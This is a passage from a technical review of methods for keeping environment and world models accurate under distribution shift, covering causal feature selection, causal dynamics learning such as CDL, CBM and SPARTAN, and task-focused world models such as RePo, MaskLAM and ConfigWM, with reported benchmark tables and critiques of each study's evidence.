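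In the earlier hinge example, a model without a hinge sensor predicted 31.5 degrees when the correct average was 43.5, because the hinge was stiff in 90% of the logged pushes but only 10% of the deployment ones. Suppose the log also records whether the hinge squeaked on the previous push, which happens for 90% of stiff hinges and 10% of oiled ones. The squeak does not move the door, but a model trained with it as an input predicts about 30.2 degrees after a squeak and 37.5 after silence. Squeaks are rarer in deployment, so the model's average prediction there is 36.2 degrees, 7.3 below the correct average. Removing the squeak from the inputs would raise that gap to 12 degrees.

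Every input to an environment model comes before the outcome it helps predict, so no input can be an effect of that outcome. Signs of an unrecorded cause, like the squeak, are the more relevant non-causal inputs.

Reddy and colleagues prove that informative inputs of this kind reduce how much the target still depends on the domain once the inputs are known. In one of their simulations, the target rose with x within each domain, but a line fitted to the pooled data sloped downward because the hidden variable differed between domains. Adding the average and spread of x in each domain as inputs corrected the direction of the slope, and adding a proxy for the hidden variable reduced the error further.

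They then used Nastl and Hardt's groups of inputs to compare five methods on real data. Besides XGBoost and an ordinary neural network, these were Group DRO, which minimizes the error in the worst training group, IRM, which looks for features that allow the same predictor to be best in every domain, and VREx, which penalizes differences in error between domains. The preprint reports these average accuracies in percent:

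| Method | Same domains: causal | Same domains: arguably causal | Same domains: all | New domains: causal | New domains: arguably causal | New domains: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.24 | 84.84 | 85.22 | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Neural network | 80.51 | 81.93 | 83.64 | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 80.92 | 83.76 | 78.40 | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| IRM | 67.91 | 68.22 | 71.17 | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
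| VREx | 54.39 | 62.32 | 59.74 | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

In new domains, every method did worst with only the strictly causal inputs, but three of the five did slightly better with the arguably causal inputs than with all the inputs. For the neural network, the inputs beyond the arguably causal ones raised accuracy by 1.7 points in the training domains and lowered it by about half a point in new ones, which is the pattern that motivates removing inputs. XGBoost gained from these additional inputs in both the training and the new domains. Irrelevant inputs had also hurt neural networks more than XGBoost in the SCM3K tests.

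The differences in new domains are small, and each method's average comes from five random settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned theirs. Still, the differences are enough to show that using all the variables is not best for every kind of model.

The evidence that hidden causes explain the results on real data is less convincing. Reddy and colleagues estimate how much information the domain adds about the outcome once all the inputs are known. For seven of eight datasets, their estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13. A yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit, so these values are impossibly high. Even an accurate estimate would show only that the relation between inputs and outcome had changed, not that a hidden common cause had changed it. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, examines why boosting methods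 such as XGBoost handle these shifts better than methods built for new domains.

### Choosing inputs that predict equally well everywhere

Instead of deciding which inputs are causes, a developer can keep the inputs that predict well in several training environments. Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, score each set of inputs by

average loss + λ · variance of the loss across environments

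with λ = 0.1 by default. Lower scores are better. Checking every set is impractical, since 50 inputs allow more than 10¹⁵ of them. Their method, CGDFS, first collects 500 plausible sets from simpler selection methods and trains a generative model to produce similar ones. It then searches for sets that are both plausible under that model and good by the score, repeats the search ten times, and keeps the inputs that appear most often.

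On 12 datasets, CGDFS beat seven other selection methods set to keep the same number of inputs. The runner-up was always invariant causal prediction (ICP), which looks for inputs whose relation to the target stays the same across environments. On the six regression tasks, CGDFS had a mean squared error about 6% to 8% lower than ICP's. Its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was higher than ICP's by 0.013 to 0.032 on four of the six classification tasks, and by 0.137 and 0.149 on the other two.

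The results show that CGDFS selected better inputs than the competing methods, but they do not include a model with all the inputs, so they do not show whether selection was better than keeping everything. The final models were linear, which makes them more sensitive to the choice of inputs. The stability gains were also uneven. On a credit-card dataset, for example, scores varied slightly more across environments with CGDFS than with ICP.

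A related system, CAFE (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026), uses causal information without discarding any inputs. It estimates which inputs affect the target directly, which affect it through other inputs, and which do neither. Three learned policies then combine inputs into new ones, for example by multiplying two of them, and receive a bonus when improvements come from probable causes. Because all the groups remain available, a wrong causal estimate makes the search less efficient but does not exclude useful inputs.

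CAFE did best on 14 of 15 datasets in a comparison with eight other ways of constructing inputs. Its most useful test for this question includes a model that uses only the original inputs. The data come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which also supplied four of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. Each cell gives the F1 score first on data like the training data and then after the shift. GRFG constructs inputs similarly but without causal guidance.

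| Task and shift | All original inputs | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.811, then 0.688 | 0.812, then 0.633 | 0.799, then 0.737 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.809, then 0.666 | 0.750, then 0.392 | 0.804, then 0.765 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.688, then 0.597 | 0.757, then 0.371 | 0.789, then 0.721 |

CAFE performed better than the original inputs after every shift, while GRFG, which constructs new inputs from whatever correlates with the target, performed worse than the original inputs. CAFE's advantage does not show that deleting inputs helps, because CAFE also adds combinations of inputs. A control experiment suggests that the causal estimates helped. With groups based on these estimates, CAFE performed 5% to 12% better than with random groups of the same size, compared with 2% to 6% better for groups based on correlation.

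### The shifts behind the conflicting results

The studies that favor keeping all inputs mostly tested different distribution shifts from the studies that favor selecting a subset. Some did not include the comparison needed to judge the effect of deleting inputs.

| Study | Difference between training and test data | Compared with all original inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Khani and Liang | None in the main tests; altered values of the redundant input in others | Yes |
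| Nastl and Hardt | Existing differences between domains, such as population groups | Yes |
| Reddy and colleagues | Existing differences between domains in eight of the same tasks | Yes |
| Machlanski and colleagues | A simulated relation that reverses | Yes |
| CGDFS | Data split by an attribute, or some inputs transformed | No |
| CAFE, controlled tests | Noise added to inputs, or a different mix of outcomes | No |
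| CAFE, survey data | A different state or a later year | Yes |

CAFE's controlled tests added noise with a standard deviation of up to half that of the input. At the highest noise level, CAFE's performance fell by 22%, compared with 54% to 61% for three other construction methods. Because the noise was added to the records afterwards, it couldn't affect the real outcomes, so the test resembles a failing sensor more than a change in the environment. A method that relies on fewer or steadier inputs has an obvious advantage in such a test. When the researchers instead changed how strongly the causes affected the target, CAFE kept its advantage for small and moderate changes but lost it for the largest.

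None of the tabular studies tests a change of policy, which can completely remove the relation between an input and the outcome. Suppose the old controller switched on a lamp whenever the hinge was stiff, and the log recorded the lamp but not the stiffness. A model with the lamp as an input correctly predicts 30 degrees when it is on and 45 when it is off. If a new controller leaves the lamp off, that model predicts 45 degrees every time. If 90% of the hinges are stiff, as before, the true average is 31.5 degrees, which is what a model without the lamp predicts.

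## Environment models that link each variable only to its causes

Whether an input is irrelevant depends on the target, so deleting a variable from the whole environment model can remove it from predictions that need it. Deleting door B from the model may improve the predictions for door A, but the robot can no longer plan to open door B.

The builders can instead prune the inputs separately for each predicted variable, keeping only that variable's Markov boundary. A dense model of this room has 12 links from inputs to predictions, but only five are needed. Researchers call the set of needed links a causal graph.

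### One test for each pair of variables

Causal dynamics learning (CDL), the method that Wang and colleagues illustrate with the two doors, infers these links from logged transitions. To decide whether door B influences door A, it compares two predictions of A′, one made from all the inputs and one made from all the inputs except door B. The average difference in log-probability is the conditional mutual information:

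I(B; A′ | A, C, u) = E[log p(A′ | A, B, C, u) − log p(A′ | A, C, u)]

This quantity is zero if door B adds no information about A′ once the other inputs are known. CDL keeps the link if the estimate on held-out transitions reaches a threshold, typically 0.01 or 0.02. One test per pair is enough under the method's assumptions, because holding all the other current variables fixed blocks every indirect route from door B to A′.

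With d state variables there are d² such pairs, and training a separate model for each would take too long. CDL trains only d networks, one per predicted variable. Each network converts every input separately into a list of numbers, then keeps the largest number at each position and makes its prediction from those. To hide an input, the program sets that input's numbers to minus infinity, so they can never be the largest. The same network can predict with all inputs, with one input hidden, or with only the inferred causes. Training includes all three cases, with the hidden input chosen at random.

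The finished graph divides the state variables into three types:

- **Controllable variables** are those that the action influences, directly or through other variables. Both doors are controllable.
- **Action-relevant variables** are beyond the robot's control but influence something controllable. An obstacle that can block door A is an example.
- **Action-irrelevant variables** are all the others, such as the clock.

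A planner can leave out the third type unless the reward depends on it. The remaining model covers everything the robot can change.

### Where the assumptions fail

The proof that one test per pair is enough relies on five assumptions:

1. Two variables are conditionally independent only if the graph implies it, and not because several effects happen to cancel out.
2. The recorded state contains everything needed to predict the next one.
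3. Every variable influences its own next value.
4. No variable influences another within the same time step, or backward in time.
5. Given the current state and action, the next values of different variables are independent.

Images usually violate the fifth assumption, since neighboring pixels change together when an object moves. A single image also violates the second assumption if it doesn't show how fast things are moving. Wang and colleagues suggest first compressing images into a few separate variables, but their experiments don't include this step.

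Redundant sensors violate the fourth assumption. The paper's example is a robot arm whose state includes both its joint angles and its hand position. If the hinge of door A had two exact sensors, each would fail the test because the other provides the same information, and CDL would delete both.

Near-duplicate inputs cause a similar problem because the test is less sensitive when inputs are correlated. In the linear example where the two doors have a correlation of 0.99, suppose door A's true coefficient equals the noise level σ. Door A then adds ½ log(1 + 0.0199), or about 0.0099, of information, which is just below a threshold of 0.01 even though door A is the one that matters.

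The log also needs enough variety, or the test can miss a real cause, as it would with the policy that hugged every teddy and no grizzlies. Hidden causes can make the test accept a variable that isn't a cause. If the log didn't record that a hinge was stiff, for example, the hinge's squeak would pass the test, and the graph would no longer show what influences what.

### Accuracy on seen and unseen states

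Wang and colleagues tested CDL in two simulated environments. The first, the chemical environment, has ten objects, each with a position and a color. Changing one object's color also changes the colors of others, according to a hidden graph. In the "collider" version, several objects affect a single one; in the "chain" version, effects pass from one object to the next; and the "full" version has many more links. The second environment is a table with a robot arm, a movable cube, a fixed cube, a cube that moves at random, and three markers that affect nothing.

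| Environment | Links classified correctly | Real links found | Inferred links that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, collider | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chemical, chain | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Chemical, full | 99.1% | 91.7% | 96.8% |
| Robot arm | 90.2% | 61.2% | 98.0% |

The robot arm result is weaker than the 90.2% score makes it look. Based on these figures, about a quarter of the 552 possible links are real, so a graph with no links would score about 75%. CDL missed roughly 50 real links. The table also uses the thresholds that gave the best match to the true graph, which is unknown outside a simulation.

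Many of the missing links connect the arm to the cubes that can block it. Contact is rare, so its mutual information is small when averaged over the log. If a cube blocks the arm in 1% of transitions and adds 1 unit of information each time, the average is 0.01 units. A model without this link could still predict the log well, but it would predict that the arm can pass through the cube, an error that a planner could exploit.

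For the main test, the researchers set the chemical objects' positions, or the markers on the table, to values far outside the training data. They then measured how accurately the models predicted the other variables, which don't depend on the changed ones. All the models had performed similarly on familiar states. On unfamiliar states, CDL stayed almost as accurate, while the researchers report that the dense models lost 60 to 90% of their accuracy in some complex environments. In the collider version, CDL predicted 97.3% of colors correctly on both familiar and unfamiliar states.

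These shifts were extreme, with the standard deviation of positions in the chemical environment rising from about 0.01 in training to 1,000 in the main test. One of the dense models, a graph neural network, matched CDL when the test standard deviation was 100 in the collider version and 10 in the other two. On the robot table, however, the graph neural network's predictions got much worse even when the markers moved to positions only a few times further out than in training.

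CDL has no advantage when every variable affects every other. In a third environment, objects on a small grid push each other around. A light object against a wall can block a heavy one, so the true graph is dense, contrary to the original designers' assumption that only heavier objects affect lighter ones. CDL correctly learned a dense model.

Dense networks can also learn to ignore irrelevant inputs without pruning. Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an ordinary network on a maze of nine cells. The training data included every move in layouts with one wall and varying numbers of moves from layouts with two. The network predicted the agent's position almost perfectly in the two-wall layouts, even for moves missing from its training data. Each wall had been both present and absent in training, so only the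 combinations were new. Pruning should help more when an irrelevant input takes values that never appeared in training.

### Using several environments or policies

Another way to find causes is to collect data in different environments. A relation that holds in all of them is more likely to be causal than one that changes. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) apply this idea to environment models in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*. They assume that each environment results from an outside change to a single variable, and that the underlying dynamics and reward stay the same.

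The first method uses invariant causal prediction, which tests whether one linear relation between a set of inputs and a target fits every environment. It keeps the inputs that appear in every set that passes. Differences between the environments identify the causes. If the environments are identical, even the empty set can pass, and the method selects nothing. The method starts with the causes of the reward, then looks for the causes of those variables, and continues until it finds no new ones. When the task is to balance a pole on a cart, for example, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but predicting later rewards also requires their velocities.

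Zhang and colleagues tested this on a system with three variables:

x₁′ = x₁ + noise, x₂′ = x₂ + noise, x₃′ = x₂ + noise

The third variable, x₃, influences nothing. After training in three environments with different noise, the method selected x₁ and x₂, and setting x₃ to new values did not change its predictions. Least squares with all three inputs gave x₃ a small coefficient by chance, so its error grew without limit as x₃ moved away from its training values. However, the computation the method requires grows exponentially with the number of variables.

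For images, the researchers trained a network to split each picture into a part that all environments share and a part specific to one environment. A second network tries to identify the environment from the shared part, and training penalizes the first network when the second succeeds. They tested the method on a simulated running robot, with two background colors in training and two others in testing. The model had lower error than one trained on the pooled data, and lower error than the same method trained on only one environment. The penalty could push the first network to leave a relevant variable out of the shared part if some of that variable's values are more common in one environment than another, because the variable would then help identify the environment.

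Most robots work in a single environment, so Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat each policy the robot follows during learning as a separate environment. They also look for a separate set of causes for each predicted variable, as CDL does. This approach depends on the policies changing how variables are correlated. The clock and the daylight in the room would stay correlated whatever the robot did, so changing the policy alone could not show which of them matters.

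A small experiment simulated a network of five computers that fail at random and make their neighbors more likely to fail. The researchers gave a counting-based model the true causes, and it quickly reached the correct probability of 0.02 for one transition under each of three policies. Ordinary counting gave different estimates for different policies while data were scarce. The five machines have 32 possible combined states, but a machine that depends only on itself and one neighbor has four relevant combinations, so each estimate can draw on about eight times as much data.

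Tomar and colleagues also tested removing inputs when predicting a single target, the knee joint of a simulated humanoid robot. Test error fell when they removed inputs that seemed unrelated to the knee and rose when they removed inputs that were probably useful. They chose both groups by judgment, but the result is direct evidence that removing inputs can help when predicting one variable.

The practical method trains two models on the same data and penalizes them when their predictions for a randomly chosen variable disagree, without explicitly identifying the variable's causes. On the humanoid, this gave a lower error than ordinary training, especially with 200,000 to 500,000 samples, but the difference disappeared with more data. Two models can agree even when both rely on the same irrelevant input, so the improvement may come partly from less noisy estimates.

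The effect on control was mixed. With five-step rollouts, the average return rose from 4,305 to 6,602 for a simulated cheetah but fell from 576 to 463 for the humanoid, even though the predictions for the humanoid had improved.

### Smaller models for a single task

CDL keeps every variable the robot can control, even if a task needs only one of them, and leaves out variables that affect only the reward. For example, a self-driving car can't influence a traffic light, and the light doesn't physically move the car, so CDL would omit the light. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with causal bisimulation modeling (CBM). Several of the researchers had also worked on CDL.

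CBM applies the same kind of information test to the reward. It then keeps the variables that influence the reward, directly or through other variables, and hides the rest from the policy. Tasks share the same environment graph, so only the reward part has to be relearned for a new task.

CBM also predicts differently, by scoring possible next values and choosing the highest-scoring one. This handles abrupt changes better, such as when a block stays still until the robot touches it. In an environment with several blocks, it raised the share of correctly classified links from 87.5% to 90.5%. The share of variables correctly kept or dropped rose far more, from 53.2% to 95.7% for picking up a block and from 59.6% to 95.7% for stacking. A few wrong links can have such a large effect because CBM follows links backward from the reward, so one false link adds a variable and everything that influences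 it. These figures assume that the true causes of the reward are known.

The researchers also tested the policies after replacing all the variables irrelevant to the task with random noise. Policies trained with CBM or with the true minimal set of variables succeeded about as often as before at picking and stacking. Policies trained with CDL's larger set got worse when its unnecessary variables took unfamiliar values. For a single task, removing variables from the whole policy protected against this change, but pruning links for each prediction did not.

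### Links that depend on the state

A fixed graph must include every interaction that could happen. If the two doors can collide when both are wide open, the graph needs a link between them, even though that link is irrelevant most of the time. With many moving objects, nearly everything is linked to everything else. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) therefore lets the graph change with the state.

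SPARTAN is a transformer, a network that controls how much information passes between objects. Unlike ordinary transformers, which give every object at least a little weight, it can switch a connection off entirely. Training removes as many connections as it can while keeping the prediction error at or below that of a fully connected model. The table shows the average number of links that differ from the reference graph.

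| Model | Pong with altered rules | Two-dimensional physics | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| Ordinary transformer | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
| One fixed graph | 5.42 | 8.77 | Not applicable |

SPARTAN predicted about as accurately as the ordinary transformer, or slightly better, in all three settings. The fixed graph had larger prediction errors, and the researchers couldn't use it for traffic because the number of vehicles varies. The traffic graphs come from people judging which vehicles mattered to a driver, so that column measures agreement with human opinion. The simulated tests gave the models objects that were already separated, which avoids one of the hardest parts of working from images.

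When a model chooses its links according to the state, an unfamiliar state can lead it to choose the wrong ones. In the chemical collider environment, Wang and colleagues compared CDL, which uses a fixed graph, with Neural Production Systems, which choose one cause for each variable depending on the state. The accuracy of Neural Production Systems fell from 88.0% on familiar states to 35.7% on unfamiliar ones, while CDL's stayed at 97.3%. The limit of one cause per variable was already a disadvantage in this environment, but it applied equally to familiar and unfamiliar states.

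### Separating the effects of actions from other changes

*DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes a simpler distinction that doesn't require separate variables. It divides each predicted change into what would have happened without the current action and what the action added. If a robot pushes a block that is already sliding down a tilted table, gravity causes the first part and the push causes the second.

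DWM (Decomposed World Model) adds a second output to an existing image-based model during training. This output must stay the same when another action replaces the logged one, but it must differ between situations. DWM treats the rest of the prediction as the action's effect and penalizes the two parts for containing the same information. It discards the extra output after training, so planning works as before. It does not remove any inputs at any stage.

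The researchers added gravity or drift to three tasks and trained LeWM, one of the image models from the AnyGoal comparison, with and without DWM. DWM raised planning success from 32% to 44% at pushing a block, from 60% to 70.7% at positioning an arm, and from 60% to 76.7% at moving between two rooms. Adding examples in which the robot did nothing did not help LeWM push the block, and it succeeded 30% of the time. On the original tasks, without gravity or drift, DWM made no clear difference.

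They then tested the block-pushing models under two directions of gravity that had not occurred in training. LeWM succeeded 30% of the time and DWM 44%. Both rates are almost the same as under the familiar gravity, so the change did little harm to either model. The test therefore shows that DWM's advantage persists after this shift, but not that DWM protects a model from damage. The advantage is also modest, at 14 percentage points, or seven of the 50 pairs of starting and goal positions used in each run.

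### Wrong graphs behind accurate predictions

Most of these methods choose links by how much they improve predictions. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, show that this can select the wrong links. They simulated four objects arranged in a ring, where a push on one object affects the next, along with three nuisance variables that affect nothing. In training, a hidden factor made the nuisance variables vary with the action. They then trained a model in which each action could enter through only one variable. In every test case, the model routed the action through a nuisance variable. The penalty for using many variables did not prevent this mistake, because the model's later steps could carry the effect from the nuisance variable to the right object.

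They fixed this by running the simulator twice from the same state, once with the action and once without it. The variable that differs after the first step is the one the action affects directly. With this information, the model identified the right object in 99.95% of test cases. Prediction error would not have revealed the problem, because the most accurate model in the comparison contained no information about which variable an action affects directly.

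Longer gaps between observations also make direct links harder to identify. In a ring of six objects, effects spread in four stages. The F1 score for direct links was 0.999 when each observation covered one stage, but it fell to 0.549 with two stages per observation and 0.337 with four, while the prediction error hardly changed. If a push travels from A to B to C between two observations, the data look the same as if A had affected both directly. CDL's fourth assumption rules this out, but a robot with a slow camera may often violate it.

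Resani and Shi trained image-based models to predict the difference between the two runs on a task in which a robot finger pushes a block. When the mass and friction changed, these models had about 20% less error in the predicted effect of an action than models that received the same runs but never compared them. However, their error in the predicted next state was more than 50% higher. Applying the method only at the end of training nearly eliminated this increase and still reduced the error in predicted effects by 13% under changed physics. The method requires a simulator that can return to an exact earlier state, which a real robot can't do.

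One precaution against wrong links is to treat each link as uncertain rather than simply present or absent. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) estimates a probability for each link. Its estimated graph for a cart balancing a pole differed from the true one, yet the method outperformed larger models early in training and did at least as well later. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) gives uncertain links partial weight, so that later training can correct mistakes. Its graphs were closer to the true physics when the training data contained stronger outside changes to the system.

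There is little evidence yet on whether learned graphs remain accurate at a much larger scale. The block environment used to test CBM has roughly 2,200 possible links, far fewer than the relations between pixels in a video. Image-based methods are often not checked against known causal graphs. *Causal-JEPA* (2026), for example, hides whole objects during training so that the model has to infer them from the others, but leaves this check to future work.

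## World models that leave out what the task does not need

A model with pruned links can still predict many variables that a task never uses. If the robot only has to open door A, the builders can leave door B and the clock out of the model, so that it neither receives nor predicts them. Changes in the clock then cannot affect its predictions. The smaller model also has less to learn, and planning with it takes less computation.

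When the state is a list of variables, the builders of a world model only need to know which ones the task requires to leave out the rest. A camera image has no such list, and the usual way of training world models favors keeping everything in the image.

### Why reconstruction favors the background

Many world models learn by reconstructing images. An encoder compresses each camera image into a latent state, a short list of numbers. The model predicts the next latent state, and a decoder turns latent states back into images. The training loss adds up the squared errors of all the pixels, so large areas count for more than small ones. If a robot covers 5% of an image and the errors per pixel are similar throughout, getting the background right reduces the loss 19 times as much as getting the robot right.

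A network with limited capacity may use most of it to model the background. *Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) introduces a test in which the background is elaborate, perfectly predictable and irrelevant to the task. One of 2,500 grids of randomly colored squares appears behind a simulated robot. The elapsed time and the robot's previous action determine which grid appears, so a model can reduce its loss by memorizing the grids.

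DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer, reproduced the background grids very well but often blurred the running robot or replaced it with background. Its average running score fell from 521 with the normal background to 158 with the grids. When the researchers instead picked one of the same grids at random at every step, DreamerV3 still learned to run. Random grids can't be predicted, so a model gains little by devoting capacity to them.

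### Value-equivalent partial models

Alver and Precup (2023), in *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning*, define precisely what a model may leave out. They describe the state by a list of features, of which a partial model covers only some. Such a model is value-equivalent if planning with it loses nothing:

V(π_m) = V(π\*)

Here V is the expected return in the real environment, π_m is any policy optimal in the model, and π\* is a policy optimal in the real environment. A minimal value-equivalent partial model contains only the features needed for value equivalence.

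In their example, a squirrel runs along a row of 16 cells to reach a nut while a hawk flies back and forth above it at five times its speed. Some cells have bushes where the squirrel can hide. The state also includes a cloud, the wind and the weather. A minimal model contains only the squirrel's position and the hawk's position and direction. Return was much lower with hand-built models that left out the hawk's direction.

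The definition concerns only the best behavior. If rain added the same bonus to every reward, a model that left out the weather would predict the wrong return but still lead to the right actions.

For models estimated from data, Alver and Precup adapt a known bound on the return that planning loses. Suppose the model is a table of transition probabilities, estimated from n samples of every combination of modeled state and action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

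2R/(1 − γ)² · √( log(2|F||A||Π|/δ) / (2n) )

R is the largest reward, γ is the discount factor, |F| is the number of modeled states and |A| is the number of actions. |Π| is the number of policies that would be optimal for this reward under some set of transition probabilities. It can be as large as |A| to the power |F|, so the bound can grow with the square root of |F|.

The squirrel's relevant features have 16 × 16 × 2 = 512 combinations. Suppose the cloud has 16 possible positions, and the wind and the weather have two possible values each. The full model then has 64 times as many states. Its worst-case bound is about eight times as large for the same n, but keeping n the same takes 64 times as much data. With the same total amount of data, the bound is about 64 times as large.

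The bound is more useful for comparing models than for predicting losses. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, even the small model could need more than 100,000 samples per combination before the bound fell below the largest possible return. In simulations with 3 to 20 samples per combination, the minimal model did lose the least. A neural network can share data between states that differ only in the weather, so it may gain less than a table from omitting the weather.

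### Three agents and some colored balls

Alver and Precup tested the idea on images using a small grid with two rooms. The agent has to reach a goal in the top room while balls move at random in the bottom one, where they can't affect the agent. Alver and Precup could not specify which features the network should keep, so they tried two indirect methods. One trains the encoder only on the value predictions, so the environment model's errors no longer influence what the encoder keeps. The other varies the irrelevant parts of the environment during training.

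One experiment compared a joint agent, whose encoder learned from both value predictions and the model, with two agents whose encoders learned only from value predictions. The joint agent and one of the value-only agents trained with only blue balls. The other value-only agent, called the varied agent, trained with blue, green, purple and yellow balls.

| Test | Joint, one color | Value only, one color | Value only, four colors |
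|---|---|---|---|
| Blue balls, as in training | Good | Good | Good |
| No balls | Failed | Better | Best |
| Red or grey balls and boxes | Failed | Limited transfer | Good |
| Further training on a task with a key | Failed | Some adaptation | Fastest |
| Planning with up to 80 steps instead of 20 | Much worse | Not reported | Near optimal |

The joint agent failed when the balls disappeared, even though the task had become no harder. This suggests that its model or value estimates depended on the balls, which had no effect on the reward. The last row fits the earlier account of rollout errors, since a model can make fewer kinds of error when it has less to predict.

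Much of the generalization came from varying the colors during training. The two value-only agents differed only in their training environments, and only the one trained with four colors handled new colors and shapes reliably. The experiment did not include a joint agent trained with four colors, so it doesn't show how much the value-only encoder contributed to that success. It also included no direct test of which features the networks had kept.

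The ranking was similar on four games from Procgen, a collection of video games with automatically generated levels. But the varied agent trained on 100,000 levels, while the others trained on 200 or 500. More varied training usually helps with new levels anyway, so these results are weak evidence for partial models.

### Weighting the pixels that matter

A developer can keep image reconstruction but make some pixels count for more. Policy-shaped prediction, the method that Hutson and colleagues propose, uses the policy to choose them. It calculates how strongly a small change to each pixel would change the robot's action. These values are noisy, so a separate network divides the image into objects, and every pixel receives the average for its object. After rescaling the weights to average 1, the method uses

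0.9 × (object's weight) + 0.1

The constant ensures that the model is still trained, if only weakly, to reconstruct everything. Early in training the policy is poor, so its sensitivity to a pixel is weak evidence of whether the pixel matters.

Another part of the method discourages the encoder from storing the robot's previous action, which the model already receives separately. The table shows average scores on two tasks. "Best earlier method" is the highest score among three methods designed to handle distractors. DrQv2 is an agent that learns a policy from images without an environment model.

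| Task and background | DreamerV3 | Best earlier method | Policy-shaped prediction | DrQv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, normal | 521 | 908 | 712 | 736 |
| Running, unrelated video | 244 | 549 | 409 | 364 |
| Running, predictable grids | 158 | 200 | 383 | 565 |
| Standing on one leg, normal | 867 | 898 | 866 | 753 |
| Standing on one leg, unrelated video | 174 | 562 | 418 | 781 |
| Standing on one leg, predictable grids | 5 | 4 | 129 | 210 |

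Policy-shaped prediction did best among the model-based agents on the predictable grids, but earlier methods did better with unrelated videos. DrQv2 scored higher than policy-shaped prediction on the grids, probably because its encoder learns only from the control task and never has to reconstruct a background. Each average comes from three runs, and policy-shaped prediction succeeded in only one of them on the harder task with grids.

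It is also unclear how much the pixel weights helped. On the running task with grids, discouraging the encoder from storing the previous action raised DreamerV3's score from 158 to 324 without pixel weights. This benchmark suits this part of the method well, because the previous action helps determine the background.

Masks are a stricter version of the same idea. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) applies them to latent action models, which learn from videos without recorded actions. One network compares two frames and summarizes the change between them in a few numbers, called the latent action. Another predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the latent action. If the background moves, the latent action may describe the background's motion instead of the robot's.

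Their method, MaskLAM, counts prediction errors only on the robot's own pixels:

(1 / number of robot pixels) · Σ over robot pixels of (predicted − actual)²

An existing image-segmentation network finds those pixels after someone marks the robot in the first frame. The table compares MaskLAM with LAPO, the same kind of model without masks, and with LAOM-Labels, which also learns from 128,000 recorded actions. Each figure is a percentage of the return (for control tasks) or success rate (for robot-arm tasks) of the expert that produced the videos.

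| Method | Control, plain | Control, distractors | Robot arm, plain | Robot arm, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 23.6 | 7.6 | 85.1 | 63.6 |
| MaskLAM | 49.3 | 35.8 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| LAOM-Labels | 60.8 | 56.6 | 72.7 | 78.1 |

The distractors were moving background videos and, in the control tasks, also camera movement and changing robot colors. They were present in both training and testing. The masks do not have to be exact. When the researchers moved the mask edges by up to three pixels in the robot-arm tasks, the latent actions still matched the real ones better than those of competing methods without action labels.

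MaskLAM still receives the whole image as input. Removing the background from the input recovered the real actions about equally well. The paper favors masking only the loss because objects outside the robot can help explain its movement, just as an escalator can help explain the movement of a person standing on it. A complete environment model would need a wider mask, because if a robot has to move a cup, the model must predict the cup as well as the arm.

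### Dropping what the model cannot predict

Another option is to stop reconstructing images. Zhu, Simchowitz and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, train the latent state to predict rewards while limiting how much information it takes from each new image. This limit is an information bottleneck. The training problem is

maximize E[Σ log q(rₜ | zₜ)] subject to E[Σ KL(p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, uₜ, image) ‖ q(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, uₜ))] ≤ ε

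Here z is the latent state, u the action and r the reward. The distribution p gives the next latent state after the new image arrives, and q predicts it without that image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are.

Suppose a television is playing in the robot's room. If the latent state included the picture on the screen, each new image would add information that q could not have predicted, which would use up the allowance ε. The picture also doesn't help predict the reward, so training tends to drop it. The latent state can still include an unpredictable event that affects the reward, such as the arrival of a grizzly.

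The bottleneck does little to make the model discard predictable detail like the colored grids, but without a reconstruction loss, little in training makes the model store the grids either. Zhu and colleagues did not test this case.

On six simulated control tasks with videos in the background, RePo learned faster and reached higher returns than six other methods. In a real room with two televisions playing random videos, a wheeled robot using RePo reached its goal in 62.5% of attempts after 15,000 training steps, while one using Dreamer never did. The videos were present during training in all of these tests.

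### Telling the model what to look for

During training, all these methods fix what counts as relevant. But when eight moving balls are in view, the relevant one may depend on the instruction. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) therefore introduces ConfigWM, which takes a short description such as "red ball" as an extra input.

Its encoder trains on pairs of images of the same moment, one with distractors and one with only the requested object and its surroundings. The encoder receives the first image and the description, and learns to predict the features that a fixed image network extracts from the second. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train a dynamics model on its outputs.

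The experiments use three simulated tasks, each with up to eight added distractors. The distractors look like the target except for their color, and they move as the target did in other recorded episodes. In the cube task, each distractor is a complete scene with its own robot arm, shown next to the real scene.

The description has a large effect on planning. Averaged over the three tasks and all levels of distraction, ConfigWM succeeded 67.8% of the time with the correct description. With a description of another object in the scene, its success rate fell to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% of a random policy.

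### Distractors in training and in deployment

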